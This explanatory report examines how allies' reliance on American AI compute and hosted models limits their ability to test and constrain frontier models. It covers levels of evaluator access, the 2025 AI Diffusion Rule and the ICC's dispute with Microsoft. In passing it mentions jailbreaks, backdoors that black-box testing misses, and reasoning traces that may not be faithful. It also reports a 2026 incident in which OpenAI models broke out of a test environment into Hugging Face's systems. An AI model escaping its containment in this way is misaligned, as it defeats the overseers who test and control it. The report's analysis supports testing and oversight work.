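# Allied dependence on American AI compute and models, and its effect on allies' ability to test and constrain them

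## What allies depend on and what it takes to test a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. American companies build most frontier models. Countries allied with the United States mostly use them over the internet, and the models run on computers owned by American companies and subject to American law.

An ally in this position faces a problem of oversight as well as the risk of losing the service. A government that lets a powerful model into its banks, hospitals and ministries has reason to find out what the model can do, whether the developer's assurances about it are true, and how to stop it if they are not. *Evaluating* a model means measuring what it can do. *Auditing* means checking a developer's claims and conduct against evidence, and *constraining* a model means imposing conditions on it or stopping its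 use. A state's safety capacity is its ability to do all three with the frontier models that people use on its territory.

### From chips to hosted access

Training and running AI models requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that support them. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. All three companies are American, but they rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

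The chips go into data centres, which are often owned by one company and used by another. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the computing power of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 0.84 to 1.7 million). An ally that buys access to Anthropic's model, Claude, therefore typically depends on at least two American companies, Anthropic and the cloud company that owns the hardware.

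Training a model on these machines produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. For testing, the weights matter more than any other link, because whoever holds them can run, study and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only hosted access, which means that users send requests, often through a programming interface (API), to a model running on the provider's computers and receive its answers. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, of which 45 were available through an API, the most common form of release.

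Very few of the developers are in allied countries. On the same count, which rests on a hand-picked list of influential models rather than a census, American institutions produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean ones five. Britain, France and Canada had one each. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter threshold, the 10²⁶ computing operations in California's frontier AI law. It found that no developer in the twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, had trained a model above that threshold by the end of July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the borderline cases, and both fall short on estimated compute. Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, but an allied company would rank at the front only on a very different measure.

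A country can host part of the AI supply chain without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the positions a country's companies hold from the work done on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Neither connection alone establishes government control. Likewise, if one American company owns a data centre in Frankfurt or Sydney and another owns the model weights running inside it, the host government has only partial control over either.

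The United States does not hold the whole chain either. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries layer by layer and places the United States among the leaders in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals and energy. European Union members make the list in every layer except compute hardware, which all the software layers need in order to run.

### How much of the world's compute is American

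Published estimates put the American share of AI compute at 70% to 80%. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 18% because they count different things.

One way to compare countries' computing power is by where the machines are. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound because it covers only verifiable systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can access many of these machines remotely.

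Counting compute by owner better indicates who could switch the machines off. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's tally of chip purchases. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but the tally excludes chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

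Epoch published the newest figures on 27 October 2026, using customs records to trace where the chips end up. The method works because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so most can be traced from one place. The figures put the United States' share of the AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same data that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, because the average Chinese chip is much weaker.

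For allies, the share left for countries other than the United States and China matters more than the two leaders' exact shares. The customs figures put it at about 18%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that puts it at only about 10% of the compute for frontier AI. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to be smaller than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation.

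Testing doesn't need computers on that scale. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity for independent testing would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, including staff. The cost of a single large training run is on course to pass a billion dollars by 2027. Many allies could afford the testing, but they can't buy the model on terms that neither the seller nor the seller's government can change.

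### Cutting off and watching

The best-known account of how a state turns this kind of position into power is "weaponized interdependence", a 2019 theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub gains two kinds of leverage. It can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or it can leave the connection open and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were financial messaging between banks and the infrastructure of the internet.

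Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the template, with a handful of products and the cloud services behind them acting as the hub. A hosted model is a chokepoint because it stops working for foreign users as soon as the provider cuts off access, and they have nothing on their own systems to fall back on. An evaluator who loses access can't test the next version or repeat earlier tests to check whether the results hold up.

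The provider's ability to watch tests is a less obvious problem, and perhaps a more awkward one for a government that tests models. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen means asking questions that a security service would rather keep secret, and the provider can see from the pattern of questions what the testers know and what worries them. Contracts can limit what the provider stores. But specialists recommend audit trails, which record who connected and what they did, as one of the safeguards that make deep access safe enough to grant, so a government that gets deeper access may also be watched more closely.

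This leverage has limits. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have little commercial interest in cutting off foreign customers. American chip supply depends on Taiwanese factories and on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so some of the hubs are outside the United States. And when a state uses a chokepoint, it encourages others to look for ways around it. Woodward and Rogoyski accept all of this, but still conclude from the American order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline, that a government can override a company's commercial preferences.

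### What each level of access reveals

Researchers usually classify an evaluator's access to a model by type of "box". *Black-box* access lets testers send requests and read the outputs. *White-box* access also lets them examine the model's inner workings, including its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these categories more finely and includes *grey-box* access, between black-box and white-box access.

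Public hosted access, the same service any customer gets, is the least an evaluator can have. It lets the evaluator see how the product on sale behaves, including whether a jailbreak (a trick for getting around the safeguards) works on it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of evidence as the necessary minimum for any audit because testers can repeat their queries easily, don't need a theory of how the model works internally, and observe how the system would behave in use. These advantages are real, but testers with only public access can't start until the model is released. If the model declines to write an exploit for a software flaw, they also can't tell whether it lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. Limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few results for sound statistics.

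Hosted access with safeguards off removes much of that ambiguity. The developer lets the tester query a version without the training that makes it refuse, or disables the filters that screen requests and answers. The tester can then estimate what the model is able to do and, by comparing the two versions, how much protection the safeguards provide. Knowing what the model can do matters even when its safeguards look good, because somebody may later find a jailbreak. Testers still cannot try every possible input, and their results depend on how skilfully they draw out the model's abilities. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a hidden trigger.

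Access to the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer, helps testers tell real inability from a refusal or a poor attempt. It can also expose a dangerous line of thought behind a harmless reply, although the written reasoning may not faithfully record what produced the answer. Fine-tuning lets testers train the model a little more on their own examples, to see whether this brings out an ability that prompting did not. Charnock and colleagues regard the result as a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do.

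This grey-box access can also include the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who samples it 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing that answer, but a tester who can read the probabilities can calculate directly how likely it is.

Testers who have the weights, or tools that give equivalent access to them, can observe the model's internal activity and intervene in it. Attacks on the internals have uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning missed, and probes can look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty. The developer can provide some of these white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, which lowers the risk of theft. Whether testers get API access or a copy of the weights may matter little to an American evaluator,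 but it matters a lot to an allied government, because API access can end at any time, while a copy in a national data centre keeps running. Even a complete copy doesn't show testers what the developer's own tests found or which filters surround the model in the commercial product.

An evaluator needs the developer's records and staff for that, and at this point evaluation turns into auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party verification of the company's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. This includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute, governance records and interviews with staff. Access to records comes in degrees. METR, an American evaluation group, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings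 did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but much less informative than reading the results. Even full access to records has a weakness, because the company under audit wrote them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the upper two levels are not yet feasible for anyone, so an ally with perfect cooperation from Washington would still lack them.

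Short testing windows limit what testers can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with less than about three weeks can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

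Most evaluators are near the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, the majority had only the access of ordinary users, while a select few had earlier or deeper access. Developers took part voluntarily and could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information.

### Who does the testing, and by what right

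A state can be good at evaluating a model without having the power to constrain it. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to finish releasing the model's weights. They compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The assessment gave the British government a good idea of what the model could do, but it did not oblige Moonshot to open its records or withhold the weights. Conversely, a government can block a service it has never tested.

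Britain tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has over 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models". That access depends on developers' consent, not a legal right, and in September 2026 AISI lost it for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Its testing also grew out of voluntary cooperation with developers, but it may no longer rest on consent alone, because an executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. Unlike AISI, CAISI also sits in a department that issues export-control orders to AI companies. Even when developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, they know the department has other powers over them.

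Bodies like these cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which depends on what its members and the developers agree to share. Most members' own institutions could not compel much either. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied started without the power to act on its findings, and outside the European Union none of those jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

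Europe is the exception because the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers that host their models elsewhere. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is less settled how closely those models can be examined, because the accompanying code of practice says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access without specifying whether that means black-box access (querying the model) or white-box access (inspecting its internals). Charnock and colleagues think the wording can support either, depending on how much more capable the new model is and how much depends on the result.

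## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers of countries

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an export control, a rule that requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain foreign places or persons. It grouped the world's countries by how much AI computing power they could buy. Earlier American controls on AI chips had applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, including close allies, and then exempted some destinations. It also contained the first American export control on model weights.

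The Bureau, which administers export controls for the Department of Commerce, gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days earlier, so nobody can measure its effect on allies. But the text is detailed enough to work out how it would have affected a government that wanted to test frontier models.

### Eighteen allies in the top tier

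Commentators call the rule's three groups of countries tiers. The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten belonged to the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau gave two criteria for membership. The government had to have measures to prevent diversion, in which chips or models end up with a forbidden buyer. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security interests it shared with the United States.

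The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. The middle tier contained the remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

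Many American allies were in that middle tier, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. All of these except Austria, Cyprus and Malta also belong to NATO, as do five middle-tier countries outside the EU (Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey). So 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the same tier as Yemen. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), infers that the United States used an unofficial filter to draw up the list, and that being a loyal ally wasn't enough without export enforcement that mirrored American practice.

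### Caps, exceptions and approved data centres

The Bureau measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Each middle-tier country had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would approve licence applications by default until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. A government could get up to double that allocation by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

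Top-tier buyers had no cap and could use a licence exception, which allows shipments without an individual licence if the parties meet its conditions. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out to train the most advanced models for companies from lower tiers. A separate exception let any buyer outside the bottom tier receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. These small purchases did not count towards the country's allocation.

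Anyone who wanted far more could apply for approved data-centre status, which the rule calls "validated end user" authorisation. Companies headquartered in the top tier could get a universal authorisation and build almost anywhere, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Other companies could apply for a national authorisation, one country at a time, with an allocation per company that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027.

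Chips in approved data centres did not count against the host country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A middle-tier country could therefore host several times its cap, as long as Washington had approved the companies that owned the chips. In effect, the cap limited the chips a country could acquire outside American supervision.

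### The first control on model weights

The Bureau added the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations to its list of controlled items, under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. Sending these weights to anyone abroad, or moving them between parties inside a foreign country, required a licence.

The Bureau exempted all open-weight models from the control. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because wide availability lets governments and independent researchers assess them. Users could fine-tune a published model without losing the exemption, as long as the extra training stayed within limits. The Bureau also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to train one as capable as the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal it.

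| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled closed models | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: 18 allies | No licence, after a one-time certification | No licence, under set security conditions | No new restriction |
| Middle: about 120 countries | Presumption of approval up to the country's cap; small purchases free of licence | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No new restriction |
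| Bottom: Macau and embargoed countries | Presumption of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No new restriction |

Access to controlled weights depended on where the holder had its headquarters. An American cloud company could store them in its own data centre in Warsaw if the building met the security conditions, but the Polish government could not receive a copy from there without a licence, which officials would refuse by default. A Polish company could not avoid this restriction by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Berlin.

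The control also covered models that allies might train themselves. The Bureau claimed jurisdiction over weights produced anywhere on chips subject to its rules, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips. If France's Mistral had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, it would have needed American permission to give the weights to a company in Prague, even though both companies are in the European Union. It would not have needed permission to publish the weights for everyone.

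### What 50,000 chips can do

Poland's national allocation of 790 million TPP, for example, equals about 49,900 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip when the Bureau wrote the rule. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. CSIS puts the price of the full allocation at roughly $1.25 billion. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that Britain opened in 2025, has about one-ninth as many chips.

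CSIS argues that the cap would have shrunk over time, because the same allocation covers only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s. This is a little misleading, since fewer but faster chips add up to the same total performance. The cap would instead have become more restrictive because Poland's allocation was fixed until the end of 2027, while the clusters that developers use for frontier training kept growing.

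The Bureau set each company's allocation for national approved data centres about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. The allocation for the end of 2026, about 270,000 H100s, is therefore the Bureau's estimate of a frontier cluster at the end of 2025. Poland's whole national allocation would have been less than a fifth of that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by then, although not in a single cluster.

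The cap would have ruled out the largest training runs but still allowed quite large ones. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of this in practice. At that rate, 49,900 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. If Poland had put its entire allocation in one place, it could have trained a model at the threshold where the weights control began.

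An evaluator needs much less hardware. Testing a closed model through hosted access uses the provider's computers, so the caps did not affect it. Testing an open-weight model takes some hardware, but not much by these standards. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that British and American testers assessed in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill the memory of 35 H100s, and 64 would leave reasonable working room. At the price CSIS gives, 64 chips cost about $1.6 million.

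Fine-tuning needs more compute than anything else a tester would usually want to do. A common method for retraining every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for Kimi K3 means at least 560 H100s. The exception for small purchases allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s per year without a licence. The Bureau combined purchases by buyers with the same ultimate owner, so a public institute might have had to share its allowance with other state bodies. Even so, it is hard to think of a realistic test that the caps would have prevented.

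The weights control was a greater obstacle, at least on paper. A testing institute in Warsaw that wanted its own copy of a leading closed model would have needed a licence, which was subject to a presumption of denial. A British institute could have received a copy without a licence, but under conditions poorly suited to white-box research. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months to run through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API. Researchers who study a model's internals need to read out large amounts of data about its activity, the kind of traffic this condition restricted.

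Developers were not giving weights to foreign governments anyway, and the Bureau observed that they closely guarded their most advanced closed models. The control would have added a legal barrier, so an institute in Warsaw that persuaded Anthropic to share weights would also have had to persuade the Commerce Department. But the rule did not stop a developer from offering the same institute deep access over an API, with safeguards off and some white-box tools included. Middle-tier testers were still limited more by what developers were willing to offer than by the rule.

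### The trouble with counting operations

The rule assumes that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations identifies the models that matter. The Bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It chose this threshold because developers had already stored the weights of models below it around the world, and no known open-weight model exceeded it. CSIS places leading models of the previous generation, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, at around 10²⁵ operations, so the Bureau was targeting models that were only just appearing.

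Less than two years later, the threshold looks badly placed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more computing.

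Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic could apparently have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models to Warsaw without a licence under ECCN 4E091, and, as far as this control was concerned, to Beijing too. The threshold would therefore have failed at its main purpose, while also removing much of the legal obstacle to independent study. The chip caps have a similar problem. If 10²⁶ operations is more than enough for a frontier model, Polish developers could have trained one in two months on Poland's allocation, provided their algorithms were as good as Anthropic's. That is a big condition, but chip caps can't control who has such algorithms.

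The statement supports only a limited conclusion, because it covers most Claude models rather than all of them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting it. These are the models that a government would most want to control or test.

The other reason is how the Bureau counted operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, its training counted too. A small model that learned largely from a bigger one's output could have exceeded the threshold even though its own training run did not. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training,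 but it remains unclear whether the figure includes the training of any such "teacher" model.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has favoured lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ alone left the incident outside regulation.

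A lower threshold would cover more models, but it wouldn't make verification any easier. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A government that can't inspect a developer's records can't reliably tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. Most of 2026's Claude models also turn out not to have crossed 10²⁶, which weakens its common use as a measure of who is at the frontier. It is therefore less significant that no company in the twenty middle-power jurisdictions had crossed it by July 2026.

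### The case for the rule and the allies' objections

The Bureau justified the rule mainly by the risk of theft and diversion. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. The Bureau considered model weights a greater risk, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and whoever has them can more easily remove the model's safeguards. It thought some risk remained even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls.

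Another of the rule's stated reasons sounds closer to safety policy. Slowing the spread of the largest clusters and the most advanced weights would allow time to understand the risks of each new generation of models and develop protections before those models reached the rest of the world. This aim is sensible, but its value for allies depends on who can use the time. The rule named two American bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy, to judge which closed models were weak enough to be exempt from the control. It gave allied testing institutes no part in that judgement and no early access to the models.

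Allies in the middle tier objected first to being ranked. On the day the Bureau announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič protested that it treated EU members unequally, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. CSIS expected frontline NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so". It worried more that countries which had accepted American controls aimed at China would now see the same powers used against them. They might respond by building a modest AI industry of their own, or by moving to open-weight models, where Chinese developers were the most prolific.

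Defenders of the rule could argue that it would barely affect most of these countries. More than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the top tier, according to industry figures cited by CSIS, and few middle-tier countries were trying to train frontier models. The exceptions and approved data centres gave the others room to grow. CSIS accepts the figures but argues that being allowed to compete still matters to a country, even if it had no chance of winning.

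On testing, the rule's defenders have the stronger argument. A middle-tier government could still have bought enough chips for its evaluators and used every hosted model on the market. But this argument depends on hosted access staying open, which the Bureau chose to allow in January 2025 without promising anyone that it would continue. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two most advanced models covered hosted access and made no exception for the 18 allies.

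### Rescission and what came after

In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Bureau promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and, later, a replacement rule. The Bureau largely adopted the critics' arguments, saying the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

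The Trump administration then shifted from limiting exports of American AI to promoting them. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications. The department requested public comments on the programme by 28 November through the Federal Register (2025). The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models, but it doesn't require the seller to let the buyer's government test those models. A country that takes the whole package gets more capable AI sooner, but it also depends on American suppliers for every layer.

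In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, as well as Israel and Singapore, which the Diffusion Rule had put in the middle tier. India joined in February 2026. Washington was now grouping countries by what they could contribute to the supply chain, which is probably easier for a middle-sized ally to accept than a published ranking. But the declaration is a political statement and gives no signatory a right to examine a model or to keep using one.

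The rule never took full effect, so allies' ability to evaluate models still depended on what developers would offer. It would have affected auditing more, though mostly to the US government's benefit. According to AGORA, approved data centres would have had to report their chip inventories to the Bureau twice a year and open their records to inspection, and companies with a national authorisation would also have had to hand over a list of their customers. An institute in Warsaw that rented machines from such a company would have appeared on that list, but the Polish government would have received no comparable information about American developers.

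The rule would have made it riskier for an ally to constrain a model, for instance by regulating or blocking it, though the ally would have kept its legal power to do so. For a company based in the middle tier, approved status required an arrangement between its government and the United States, and the Bureau could revoke that status if either side withdrew. A middle-tier government in a dispute with Washington over an American model would therefore have risked its own country's largest data centres.

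## Reliance on American cloud companies and the Microsoft dispute at the International Criminal Court

The Diffusion Rule never took full effect, but American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague have already disrupted computer services in an allied country. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It relied on an American cloud company much as allied governments do, and the US government objected to its work, although that work doesn't include testing AI models.

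Cloud companies rent out computing and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 72% of Europe's cloud market, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025).

### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order and sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

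Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists in June that the company had never stopped serving the court. This didn't quite answer the report, which was about the email account of one man, chief prosecutor Khan. A Microsoft spokesperson had already told the German technology site heise online, in *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, that the company was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version, in which Microsoft maintained that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

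Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off (transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). He compared this to Parliament's digital service deciding which MPs can use its email. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. By then, reports indicated that the company had warned the court that it would lose Microsoft's service entirely unless it cut Khan off.

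Nobody disputes that Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions, that Microsoft and the court discussed it, or that the court as a whole kept its service. It is unclear who disabled the account and exactly what Microsoft threatened. If the reports of a warning are right, who disabled the account matters little, because the court was choosing between losing one account and losing all of them. Even without a specific American order to close the account, the general ban on supporting Khan was enough to put Microsoft at risk of prosecution.

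### From one official to the whole court

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, a senior court official, said the court had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", according to Brussels Signal (2025). By September 2026 the court was using openDesk, according to a Financial Times report cited in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance.

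Office software was probably easier to replace than Project Harmony, the platform where the prosecutors keep and analyse their evidence. The prosecutors built it with Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and the two companies' joint venture. According to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the platform also uses evidence software from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract, and storage from a Boston company. Benjamin Thorne, a lawyer who studies the court's use of technology, warned in the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) that the platform might remain a critical vulnerability.

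European suppliers can withdraw too. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). A single report in the Russian trade press is weak evidence, but such a withdrawal would be easy to explain, because the American penalties can also apply to foreign companies, and a Dutch cloud provider may need American software, banks or customers to stay in business.

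On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell et al., 2026) reported that American companies got six months to end their business with it. The Treasury issued four licences permitting some dealings to continue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows whatever is necessary to maintain the court's operations for 180 days, until early April 2027, and another covers information technology services. Some American technology suppliers may therefore be able to keep serving the court, but only for as long as the Treasury permits it.

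The wider sanctions also undermine a legal argument that Microsoft had reportedly prepared after the Khan affair. According to heise online, Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company merely supplies a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees may use it. That argument might work when Washington sanctions one employee, but not when it sanctions the customer itself.

Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly objected. The EU could also use its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". The statute would put pressure on a company like ProcoliX to keep serving the court, but it couldn't protect the company from American penalties.

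### The power to switch a service off

Chavez distinguishes between two American powers that European politicians often confuse, the "kill switch" and the "long arm." These correspond to the chokepoint and panopticon effects in Farrell and Newman's theory.

The United States can cut off foreign users' access to American technology mainly through sanctions and export controls. To sanction the court's officials, the president first declared a national emergency. According to the *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, the legal basis was his finding that any attempt by the court to investigate or prosecute people under American protection was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States. Officials can then add names to a list, and American companies must stop doing business with anyone on it. Violators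 face up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines.

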